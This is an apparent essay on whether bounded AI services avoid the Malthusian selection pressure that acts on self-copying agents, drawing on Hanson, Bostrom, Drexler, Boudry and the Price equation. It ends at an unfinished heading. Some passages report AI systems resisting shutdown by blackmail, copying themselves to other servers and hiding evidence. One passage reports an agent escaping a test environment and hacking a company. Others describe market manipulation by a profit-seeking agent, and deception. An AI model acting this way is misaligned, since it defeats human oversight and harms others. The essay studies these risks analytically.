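# Whether bounded AI services escape the selection pressure that acts on autonomous agents

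## Services, agents, replicators and the Malthusian worry

The Malthusian worry about artificial intelligence is that digital workers able to copy themselves would multiply until they had used up the abundance that AI creates. Each worker, and anyone who had to compete with it for pay, would then live at bare subsistence. The worry is named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that human population tends to outgrow its food supply. Writers on the far future have developed the idea mainly for computer copies of human minds. One reply is that firms can instead supply AI as services that do a bounded task and stop, and that such services have no drive to reproduce. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what causes the copying.

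### Surplus and numbers

In Malthus's model, people who earn more than they need to survive raise more children. The larger population works the same land, so income per head falls. The population stops growing when the typical person earns only enough to survive, which is called the Malthusian condition. A better plough or a new crop raises incomes for a while, but the population then grows until people are back at their old standard of living.

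Income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of the economy minus that of the population. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), the world economy had grown by about 3 percent a year over three decades, while population growth was just over 1 percent, so average income grew by nearly 2 percent a year. Malthus's forecast failed because the economy grew faster than he expected and the population grew more slowly.

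*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that two things limit human population growth. The first is preference. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. The second is biology, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Neither limit is a law of economics, and Bostrom thinks that evolution or technology could remove both and that income would then drift back towards subsistence.

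### What happens when copying a worker is cheap

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had already described a world in which biology no longer limits how fast a population can grow. He imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. He calls the model an upload. Because an upload is software, a second one needs no childhood or schooling and can start work as soon as someone has paid for the hardware.

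Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way whether more of her kind exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which means that its wages must cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, nobody has to pay for the copy's hardware, because the copy can borrow the money and repay it from earnings. But each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage. Uploads who accept this reasoning keep making copies until the wage reaches their minimum. A few such uploads are enough to drive wages down, provided they cannot collude to hold them up. The wage for all contract lawyers then falls close to the lowest that any one capable upload will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of that upload.

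On the argument so far, the wage floor depends on taste, and few people today would agree to work for subsistence pay. Hanson argues that tastes would change, because copying favours uploads who value life even when it is hard, and lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. Something similar can happen among humans. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. A taste for large families takes many generations to spread through a human population, but uploads could go through as many rounds of copying as factories and credit allow. Hanson expects uploads to give up spending that does not raise productivity enough to cover its cost. He does not expect them to become as poor as possible, since a lineage that copied itself recklessly would lose out in the long run to one that invested.

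Hanson says his argument holds only if copying is fast and cheap, and enough uploads want copies, can afford them and have permission to make them. He also thinks total wealth would rise. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could grow richer even as wages collapsed.

Two decades later he turned the scenario into a book. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for brain emulation, estimates that about a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs, along with a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, would push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. He calls such wages Malthusian and points out that most humans lived on them before industry. Ems on these wages need not go hungry or feel pain. Strong global regulation of copying could prevent the outcome, he adds, but it would take surveillance that is hard to manage.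 In an interview with Gizmodo he broke the wage for a given job into parts, which amount to a short formula:

w = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of copies that share the training, and e is the extra amount needed to get a second productive em to compete. If training costs a million dollars and a million copies use it, each copy has to earn back one dollar. The training cost per copy shrinks as the number of copies grows, and competition keeps e small, so the total is mostly the cost of hardware.

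Bostrom reaches the same conclusion by considering population growth. He notes that a population of uploads could double in days or less, and that artificial intelligences could also reproduce almost instantly. If the population doubled every week, the economy would have to do the same just to keep income per head constant. Without social limits on reproduction, he argues, scarce resources would lower average income until frequent copying became unaffordable, though he does not predict that this will happen.

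Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the online reading group digest *Superintelligence 17*, argues that if each new being receives a share of a common pool, numbers are likely to rise to the limit of resources. Its proposed solution is to require parents to endow their offspring from their own wealth. This rule would protect the pool but do much less for wages, because Hanson's copies draw on no pool and repay their own loans.

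The shortest version of the argument doesn't depend on what the worker wants. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that builders can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. If they produce digital minds until the wage of one more mind only just covers its cost, wages could fall towards machine subsistence as natural resources run short. In Hanson's story the lawyer has to consent to being copied, but here an investor's decision to produce more minds is enough.

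The economics also applies to machines that aren't copied brains. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models machines that first raise human wages by complementing human labour and later lower them by taking over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also describes it as highly plausible that human pay will fall below what a human needs to live on, with land and energy as the long-run limits.

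### Services, agents and wrappers

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), by K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing range of systems that each perform some kind of task, until together they can do nearly everything, including developing new services. The collection would supply the generality that other writers expect from a single artificial mind. In an earlier talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) said that services act "in bounded time with bounded resources", the phrase that matters most for the Malthusian question. An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request, within limits of time and resources, and then stops.

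Translation is Drexler's favourite example, and a simple version of it will serve throughout. A law firm sends a Portuguese contract to a translation service. The service returns an English text, and the run ends. If the firm has a second contract, it makes a second call, which starts afresh. Drexler describes such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. It may draw on enormous knowledge, since translating a chemistry textbook well takes some chemistry, and it may translate better than any human. Neither the knowledge nor the skill makes the task longer or gives the system anything of its own to do after it returns the text. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report, written by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2019, illustrates this with an imaginary Google Translate that can handle multilingual puns in hundreds of languages but has no desire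 even to become better at translating. In Drexler's scheme, a separate development process improves the service, which contains no machinery for building its successor.

An autonomous agent, by contrast, keeps pursuing goals over time and chooses its own next actions. Drexler uses the word "agent" more loosely, for any system best thought of as directed towards goals, planning and interacting with the world, so he counts a self-driving car as an agent. He regards agents as one class of product among others, and many of them do bounded jobs. A car that takes a passenger to the station and parks therefore counts as a service here, even though it plans, whereas a program with a bank account and a standing instruction to make the account grow counts as an autonomous agent. Many cases fall in between, and Drexler concedes that nobody has a sharp definition.

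Software can also turn a service into an agent without any change to the model inside it. An agent wrapper is the software around a model that turns single calls into continuing action. It includes instructions, a memory that lasts from one call to the next, tools such as a browser or a payment account, and a loop that calls the model again when it has finished. Suppose a programmer puts the translation service inside such a wrapper, along with a general language model that decides what to do next. The program searches the web for untranslated manuals, offers their publishers a price, sends each accepted job to the translation service, collects the fee and goes back to searching. The translation service still stops after each document, but the program as a whole keeps running, and someone who looked only at the calls to the translation service could not tell that it was part of such a program.

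### Replicators and Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything of which copies are made", as quoted in the philosopher Godfrey-Smith's *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000). The definition is deliberately broad and leaves open who or what does the copying. Many accounts adopt a stronger definition, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, which introduces replicators as "things that self-replicate". The biologist Richard Lewontin objected that even genes don't self-replicate, because a cell's proteins build new genes using the old ones as models. Godfrey-Smith reports this objection and also the opposite problem, that the broad definition includes far too much, such as human thumbs, which in a sense produce more thumbs.

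Dawkins's distinction between passive and active replicators offers a middle course that avoids most of the difficulty. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarizes an active replicator as one that influences its own probability of being copied. In this sense, a replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how many copies are made. A catchy tune qualifies, even though people do all the copying. The tune has no drive to reproduce, which is a narrower notion and means a system's internal disposition to bring about copies of itself. Hanson's uploads may have such a drive.

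Lewontin also wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps the most cited summary of how natural selection works. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in rate of copying: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
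- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so it could be cultural as well as genetic. He also applies the conditions to molecules, cells and whole populations, so the individuals need not be organisms. Anything whose variants become more or less common in this way is a unit of selection.

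The list does not include scarcity. Darwin came to natural selection by way of Malthus, but Lewontin points out that selection does not require competition for a scarce resource. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, a flask that starts with one cell of each will hold 512 cells of the first and 64 of the second after three hours. The faster strain has gone from half the population to almost nine tenths, and no cell has gone short of food. Selection can therefore change each strain's share of the population for a long time without producing the Malthusian condition, in which members have only enough to live on. Evidence that selection acts on a population does not by itself show that its members are headed for subsistence, because that also requires a limit on resources.

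Hanson's contract lawyer and the translation service could both work for the same law firm. The lawyer weighs offers, takes on debt and agrees to be copied. The translation service does none of these things, and the company that sells it decides how many copies to run based on demand and the price of hardware. Does removing the drive to reproduce from the AI also remove the Malthusian mechanism from the economy that uses it?

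## The argument that bounded services have no drive to multiply

The case for answering yes starts from the origin of drives. Animals try to stay alive and breed because they descend from animals that did, whereas a translation service exists because it translates well. In its strongest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Malthusian growth requires entities that multiply until they reach the limit of their resources.
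2. Entities multiply in this way because they have drives to survive and reproduce.
3. Such drives come from natural selection acting on whole organisms, which either survive and reproduce or leave no descendants.
4. Developers and customers select AI services for how well they perform tasks.
5. Therefore AI services do not fuel Malthusian growth.

The argument is reconstructed mostly from Drexler's work. He asserts premise 3, that drives such as self-preservation come from the way evolution selects organisms, and premise 4, that people select AI systems for their performance on tasks. Premise 1 comes from the Malthusian literature, and Drexler's essay on AI drives does not discuss population growth. He does not assert premise 2 either, and his account of how AI systems gain resources counts against it.

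The conclusion follows only if two premises are read strictly. Premise 2 has to mean that only a drive makes a population grow to its limit. If an owner can multiply something that has no drives, it matters little whether services have them. Premise 3 has to mean that drives come only from the selection of whole organisms, since otherwise a service might acquire them another way.

### Organisms and engineered systems

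Drexler argued in 2019 that many forecasts of AI implicitly assume an advanced system will resemble an animal. It will exist as an individual, learn from its own experience, improve by modifying itself, persist continuously and pursue goals in the outside world. None of this has to hold for software, which engineers assemble from components and train on data pooled from many sources. Downloading a file creates a new instance of a program, whereas a new animal has to be born and grow up. A program also needs only the skills for its task, not the general skills an animal needs to stay alive. The most important difference for premise 4 is that success is measured by reproductive fitness in evolution and by "fitness for purpose" in engineering.

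The comparison with animals gives the argument only limited support. Drexler describes continuous existence and action in the world as optional for AI systems, so builders can include them or leave them out. Because copying an AI system is as easy as downloading a file, its population also escapes the biological limit that Bostrom described, the years it takes to bear and raise a child. Engineering therefore removes an animal's reason to multiply, but also most of what slows its multiplication.

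### Why a finished task gives no reason to grow

A system with no evolutionary history might still seek survival and resources because they help it achieve its other goals. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it continues to exist, keeps its goals intact, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and controls more resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky noting around 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. If services reasoned this way, premise 3 would be false, because a drive to expand would come from intelligence and a goal, without evolution.

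Drexler replies that instrumental convergence applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. A translation service's goal ends with the text it returns, so acquiring more servers to translate a single contract would waste resources. Developers can train such waste out of a system, along with any planning the task does not require.

Drexler extends the point from translation to the whole business of supplying services. A person or system has to ask users what they need, choose and configure the right models, supply them with resources, monitor quality, pool data and install upgrades. Each of these jobs has an end and must be finished without undue cost or delay. Even the developers who improve a service can be AI services, which other services improve in turn. In his January 2026 overview, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says more bluntly that optimizing an assignment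 with a deadline and a budget means using fewer resources.

This part of the argument is convincing for any single task but less so for a long series of tasks. Drexler's list of bounded jobs includes "supplying necessary resources", and a company that completes one such job whenever demand rises will keep growing, even though each job ends.

### Tropisms

Drexler thinks the pull towards survival and resources persists in an economy of services, but at the level of the whole system. He calls it a tropism, the botanical term for growth towards something such as light. He uses the word to mean a tendency that emerges from many local incentives, with no agent planning the result.

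He goes through the convergent goals one at a time. An AI system, like other software, can best avoid being scrapped by providing a valuable service without disrupting its own operation. Security services protect its integrity but also make it possible to upgrade or replace it, so they don't protect the survival of any one version. Competition pushes hardware and software to improve, but the improvement consists of many separate research jobs. AI systems typically acquire resources by providing value in competition with other services, or by theft and fraud. He remarks that entities in the global economy already pursue all of these goals.

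Drexler distinguishes a tropism from a will. It may be useful to speak of the will of an ecosystem or an economy, he says, but neither is an agent that forms intentions. He also rejects the idea that a diffuse system of services would turn itself into an agent because agents are better at gaining resources. He considers this circular, since the system would already have to be an agent to act on that reason.

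This is a good reply to the fear that a network of services will start scheming as one mind. It does little to answer the Malthusian worry, because Malthus's model requires only that population size depends on resources. If the translation service gets more servers because it translates better than its rivals, it has acquired resources without wanting them, as Drexler describes. His account of tropisms is therefore evidence against premise 2, that entities multiply to their limits because they have drives.

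Drexler came close to saying so when he revisited the report four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. Developers are under pressure to make large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, smaller and cheaper to run. But greater capability tends to raise demand, which increases the number of running instances and the resources they use. He added that "Darwinian pressures evoke agentic tendencies" over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast.

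### What machine learning selects

Drexler (2025) gives the fullest defence of premises 3 and 4 in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He starts from the principle that how selection works determines what survives, and so what exists. Evolution selects among whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive long enough to breed passes on no genes, and every living thing is the product of billions of years of unbroken DNA copying. Self-preservation had to come first, and intelligence developed because it served survival and reproduction.

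Machine learning selects at several levels, and Drexler asks what counts as success at each of them. The lowest level consists of parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes them in small steps, and in its simplest form each step follows the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all the network's parameters, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the network performs on its training tasks. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the other way, by an amount that depends on the step size η. In ordinary training, L contains no term for how long the system will exist or how many copies people will run. At the levels above, researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably produce useful systems,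 and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. Drexler finds no level at which an individual system's persistence is the target.

He also points to differences in how information accumulates. A network that performs badly halfway through training still supplies a gradient that shows how to improve it, whereas an organism that dies without offspring affects later generations only because its genes are missing from them. Good ideas also cross between lineages in a way that genes rarely can. A research team can adopt another team's architecture after reading the paper, but bats will never get the wings that birds evolved. These differences weaken the analogy with organisms, but some designs can still become more common than others, as when every laboratory copies the same one.

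Even if training did favour persistence, it would often be hard to say what was supposed to persist. Developers increasingly build compound systems, which combine several models and other programs. Such a system may start dozens of models on demand, give each a short job and then shut them down. The law firm's contract might pass through one model that reads the scanned pages, another that translates them and a third that checks the legal terms, and none of them would still be running an hour later. Drexler's other example is fleet learning, in which many copies of a deployed system share updates from their pooled experience, so the knowledge outlasts every individual copy. He makes the same point about AI that helps to develop AI, which people call self-improvement. Developers create, modify and discard the tools in that pipeline, so no single system lasts through the process and improves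 itself.

Drexler calls the resulting behaviour responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. He expects longer tasks to require lasting memory and accumulated skill, but not a self that wants to continue, which he says "isn't even useful for performing tasks". For large projects, he recommends dividing the work as human organizations do. Some AI systems would draft plans, people would choose among them with AI advice, and other systems would carry out the work within fixed budgets or check the results.

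*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on LessWrong, takes the opposing view that systems able to carry out long tasks also tend to want things. In the discussion, someone objects that a person can work out a plan for destroying the world without wanting to carry it out. The reply is that this person still wants something, and that the question was whether a system could do such work without wanting anything at all. Perhaps it could not, but a planner that wants only to finish its plan has a bounded goal, which gives it no reason to multiply. The discussion also includes a concession to Drexler's side, that language models do not seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or a scaffold (another name for an agent wrapper) tries to give them some. Both sides can therefore agree that a lasting goal may come from the software around the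 model.

### Drives learned from human text

When the engineer Keith Henson forwarded the essay to a mailing list, another member, John Clark, wrote that he was surprised to see Drexler still making the argument. Clark said that AI systems had already used blackmail to avoid being switched off, copied themselves to other servers, and tried to hide the evidence. He thought this was to be expected, because an intelligent system knows that it can't achieve anything while it is off.

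In his essay, Drexler explains behaviour of this sort by what he calls the mimicry channel. Language models learn to predict text written by people, who value their own existence, seek power and make long-term plans. A model picks up these patterns and can reproduce them when the context calls for them. Drexler contrasts them with an animal's drives, which organize everything about it. The learned patterns depend on context, and further training can change them. He put the danger more strongly in his earlier update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, where he wrote that models can play the part of systems that propose plans for world conquest, and that in playing it they become such systems.

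The Malthusian question depends less on where a pattern of behaviour came from than on how long it lasts. If a model plays the role of a self-preserving program during one call, the behaviour ends with the call. But if the model runs inside a wrapper that assigns it the same role at every step, the behaviour may continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. A population of such programs could seek money and hardware even though none of them had a drive in Drexler's foundational sense.

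So premise 3 fails on the strict reading, which requires that drives come only from the selection of organisms. Drexler doesn't hold the strict version. In a footnote he lists several ways AI systems can come to show goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. Besides mimicry, they include architectures that maintain goals persistently and reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment and a training program adjusts it according to a score, the reward. He adds that even in reinforcement learning the designers specify the goal from outside. Rewards update parameters, and a system that has learned to win a game has not learned to want to play often, or at all. He calls behaviour from all these sources contingent agency, which depends on particular conditions and design choices. He expects training methods, architecture and governance to be able to deal with it, whereas an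 inherent drive would be much harder to counter.

In his January 2026 overview, he takes the same position and concedes that the essay's title "drops important qualifiers". With the qualifiers restored, premise 3 is that drives like an animal's do not arise by default in machine learning. The essay gives good reasons to believe this, but the qualified premise supports only the weaker conclusion that AI services will not by default have a drive to multiply.

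### A stake in being copied

In *What Does AI Want?*, published in July 2026, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a version of the argument that depends less on psychology. His earlier paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will give AI systems instincts to preserve themselves, dominate and accumulate resources.

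Boudry uses deception to explain his position. In biology, to deceive is to send false information in a way that benefits one's own survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know it is deceiving anyone, and its genes have no intentions. But the genes have something like interests, because how common they are in the next generation depends on whether the mimicry works. Boudry calls anything with such a stake a "locus of interest". It requires a feedback loop in which behaviour affects how much gets copied, and the future of some cohesive agent must depend on the outcome.

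According to Boudry, a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. It can produce text that looks deceptive, just as it can produce declarations of undying love. He thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. An evolved creature's goals are drives that it carries into every situation, and they belong to a self that seeks to preserve itself. A computer program's goal is a narrow target that depends on context. If nobody asks an AI system anything, he writes, it will sit there until the end of time.

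This improves on talk of wanting because it replaces a question about a system's inner life with the question that defines a replicator, which is whether a thing's features affect how often it gets copied. For a single deployed model with fixed parameters, Boudry's answer seems right, because misleading a user doesn't change the model's parameters.

Over several releases of a product, a model's behaviour can affect future copying. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's reply to three scientists who had warned about evolving AI, says that deceptive behaviour seems to reduce a model's fitness, because AI laboratories respond by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. Boudry can consistently accept this and still hold that a model has no stake in its own copying, because the effect depends on developers' decisions, and he regards selection under human control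 as breeding, which differs from evolution in the wild. But then the model lacks a stake only in the sense that people decide what to copy, so it does not follow that its behaviour makes no difference to the number of copies.

Boudry also concedes that natural selection in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own after millions of rounds of copying. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and remarks that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone. He is right, but this counts against premise 2, because a virus multiplies as long as it has hosts to infect, even though it has no wants at all.

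A reader of Boudry's July essay objected that it was already out of date. According to the reader, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and over a weekend moved its control software from one public service to another without human help. The reader called this functional self-preservation and replication. The incident suggests that an agent with a task can hold on to computing resources even though evolution never shaped it, so it is further evidence against the strict reading of premise 3. It is weaker evidence of a growing population, which would require the agents best at holding on to resources to leave more copies than the others. The reader described only one operation, with no later generations.

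### What happens outside the model

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose that an hour of machine translation costs one dollar in hardware and electricity and sells for three. The company that sells it will rent more hardware, and so will its competitors, until the price has fallen to a little over a dollar. Every run of the service still ends when it returns its text. No copy wants anything, and the developers trained the model only to translate, so premises 3 and 4 are both true. Yet the number of copies has grown as far as demand and the cost of hardware allow. The example conflicts only with premise 2, the claim that growth of this kind needs a drive, and neither Drexler nor Boudry gives a reason to believe that claim. The example does not show that anyone ends up at subsistence, which would take further assumptions about who lives on the proceeds.

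Premise 4 may well be true of a model in training, but selection continues after the model leaves the laboratory. Drexler recognizes this in the footnote on contingent agency. After reinforcement learning, mimicry and architecture, he lists a source of self-preserving behaviour that he considers worse: "economic optimisation pressures on AI/corporate entities (beware!)". While the other sources concern how people train or design an AI system, these pressures act on the system together with the company around it, and a training objective that rewards only good translation does nothing to prevent them.

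Drexler's 2019 report asked readers to imagine a reinforcement learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news, or crash a power grid, to bring the price down. Drexler warned of enormous risks if autonomous corporations applied a broad understanding of people to unconstrained profit-making. He also wrote that evolutionary pressure can turn lesser cognitive systems into powerful agents, as it did with the ancestors of humans, and that the unintended emergence of such agents from AI services must be a real concern.

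The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whom Boudry was answering, make a similar point about selection from training through use. In a passage Boudry quotes, they say that a firm may select its models for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, hostile users for skill at attack, and markets for early release over safety. Boudry replies that people still do the choosing at each stage, so this is not blind natural selection. Drexler compares the process to breeding domestic animals, and worries mainly that it will produce AI that pleases people to their detriment. Neither answer restores the argument, because if people at several stages decide which systems to run more of, and on different grounds, then performance on the training task is only one of the things that determine how many copies there are.

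The owner of the program that finds untranslated manuals and sells translations of them could run ten versions with different instructions, shut down the eight that earn least, and start four new copies of each of the other two. All ten versions use the same translation model, which its developers selected only for translating well. But the owner would be selecting instructions by how much money each version earns, and could repeat the process the following week.

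## Selection without a drive to reproduce

None of the ten versions of that program does anything to get itself copied, since the owner does all the copying. Many living things also evolve and multiply because something else copies them, and some became more common after losing most of their own means of spreading. These cases count against the strict reading of premise 2, which holds that a population grows to its limit only if its members have a drive to reproduce.

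### Viruses and crops

A virus can't reproduce alone. It enters a cell, and the cell copies the viral genes and makes protein coats for new virus particles. The virus's genes include instructions for the copying, but Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) removed the need for the virus to supply even these in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. They worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They put the RNA in a test tube with raw materials and replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After each round of copying, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients.

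According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, after 74 rounds the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the stretch that the replicase recognizes. The enzyme finishes a short molecule sooner than a long one, so shortened versions took over. Another review, *Protein engineering*, reports that the final molecule propagated 15 times faster than its ancestor. One of the lost genes was for the replicase. A virus in the wild needs that gene, but here the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the replicase does the replicating, although the title of the 1967 paper calls the RNA "self-duplicating". The experimenters also influenced which changes helped the RNA spread. When they added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying,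 the RNA picked up three mutations within 25 rounds and became more resistant to it.

Farmers did something similar to grasses without planning it. A wild grass spreads by dropping its ripe seeds. A farmer who cuts the stalks brings home mostly the grain that is still attached, and sows some of it the next year. Over many harvests, the crop comes to keep its ripe seeds attached. *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* describes this kind of change as selection without foresight, and most archaeologists and biologists accept that it produced at least some of the traits of domesticated plants. *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture* explains that cereals have now lost the ability to disperse and depend on people to sow them. In root crops, selection for bigger tubers often led to sterile plants, which people grow from pieces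 of tuber. In one yam species, most of the 30 female samples that researchers examined were completely sterile.

These crops are far more numerous than their wild ancestors were, despite having less of a drive to reproduce. But wheat still grows its own seeds, so the RNA in the test tube is a closer match for a software file, which does nothing towards its own copying.

If one program displaces another because of how it behaves, the market changes in the same way whether we call the extra copies offspring or the growth of one product. Botanists have had the same argument about plants. All Red Delicious apple trees come from a single tree in Iowa (Godfrey-Smith 2009, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*), and some biologists would count them all as one scattered individual. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, rejects this as a general rule because it would mean that bacteria do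 not reproduce when they divide, so a strain that spread because it could tolerate a toxin would not be an example of natural selection. The same reply applies to treating a program installed on a thousand computers as one growing product.

Godfrey-Smith calls things like viruses and genes "scaffolded reproducers" because they need a great deal of outside machinery to reproduce, while a cell contains the machinery it needs. Scaffolded reproducers can still undergo natural selection. His only test is whether they meet Lewontin's three conditions, and he applies it to artifacts and ideas as well as organisms. A prompt that people paste from one project into another can pass this test, though it is harder to say what reproduction would mean for a whole firm.

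### Butler's clover

The objection that machines multiply only because people make them do so predates the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler answers it in *Erewhon* (1872), in a treatise that persuades the people of his imaginary country to destroy most of their machines. Its writer grants that steam engines will never mate and bear young. But plants and animals reproduce in very different ways, and he thinks that a machine that systematically produces other machines has some kind of reproductive system.

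He answers the objection that machines need people to reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which needs the bumblebee. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, just as people are part of the machines'.

He then considers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind, as when a machine makes a thimble but no thimble makes another. Butler has him answer that most ants and bees never breed either, and leave it to a few members of the colony. He says we are misled when we think of a complicated machine as a single thing. Each part of a steam engine comes from "its own special breeders", the machines that make only that part, so the engine is more like a city than an animal. The description also fits the translation program with its wrapper. One company may have trained the translation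 model, another may have trained the general language model, and a third may have written the payment tool. People have kept or dropped versions of each part separately.

Butler's writer admits that the parallel is incomplete and probably always will be. The largest gap is that people can decide there are enough machines, whereas a bee has no view about how much clover there should be. Boudry and his critics disagree mainly about how much this control matters. The argument also depends on calling the bee part of the clover's reproductive system, when one could just as well call it an outside helper. Natural selection works the same way under either label, because clover with more nectar leaves more seeds if bees visit it more often.

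### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation that makes this precise. It compares two groups, usually a generation of parents and the generation of their offspring. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The terms have the following meanings:

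- z is the trait of interest, expressed as a number for each parent. E stands for an average over the parents, so ΔE(z) is the change in the average trait from one group to the next.
- w is relative fitness. It is the share of the second group that descends from a given parent, divided by that parent's share of the first group. Its average is always 1.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and Gardner takes it as the definition of selection.
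- Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. E(w Δz) averages this difference, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring. Gardner calls it transmission, and it is zero if every copy is exact.

Suppose two wrappers around the same translation service each have half the market. One upsells its customers. After translating a contract into English for a law firm, for example, it offers the firm a certified copy or a German version. The extra income pays for advertising, and its installations grow by 20% every quarter. The other wrapper only returns the translation, and its installations stay level.

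Let z be 1 for an installation that upsells and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of z is then the upselling share of the market, which starts at 0.5. The whole market grows by a factor of 1.1, so relative fitness is 1.2/1.1, or about 1.091, for the upselling wrapper and 1/1.1, or about 0.909, for its rival. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, z) = (0.5 × 1.091) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.045

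Software copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero, and the upselling share rises from 50 percent to 54.5 percent in one quarter. After t quarters the share is 1.2^t / (1.2^t + 1), or about 86 percent after ten. The quarterly gain shrinks from 4.5 percentage points in the first quarter to 2.3 in the tenth because variation falls as one wrapper's share grows.

Inexact copying can cancel this increase. If one in twelve customers who would otherwise have the upselling wrapper deletes the sales pitch from its instructions, the transmission term in the first quarter is −0.045, and the wrapper's share stays at 50 percent.

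The equation has no term for what does the copying or why. With the same growth factors, the upselling share would be 54.5 percent whether customers installed the wrapper because they saw an advertisement or the wrapper installed itself on new machines. Selection therefore doesn't require the thing being copied to have a drive to reproduce.

The equation also describes only shares. If the upselling wrapper kept the same number of installations while its rival lost a sixth of its own every quarter, the upselling share would follow the same path to 86 percent, even though the market was shrinking. As with Lewontin's bacteria, the calculation shows which variant is gaining share but not whether the population is growing towards a limit, which is the subject of premise 2.

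Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer who plans to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is useful information for someone who doesn't yet know what the game is about, and that the equation defines selection generally enough to cover things that aren't alive. But the equation doesn't show whether upselling helps a wrapper. The factor of 1.2 in the example is an assumption, and a wrapper that annoyed its customers could have a factor below 1.

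In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) applies the same equation to AI programs that design their own successors. In his model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give its descendants. He finds it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs, since a program's code and the computer it runs on mechanically determine the successors it designs.

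Harris also shows why selection needs reliable copying as well as differences in success. If copies are exact, average fitness cannot fall. In the example with the two wrappers, the average growth factor rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in the first quarter. But if each program designs something new, average fitness can fall, even towards zero, because a successful program may design poor successors. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact, "locked" copy of itself. Under these assumptions, fitness concentrates at the highest level the programs can reach. Ordinary software meets the copying condition because anyone with the file can run it again unchanged.

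### Twenty agents in a simulated market

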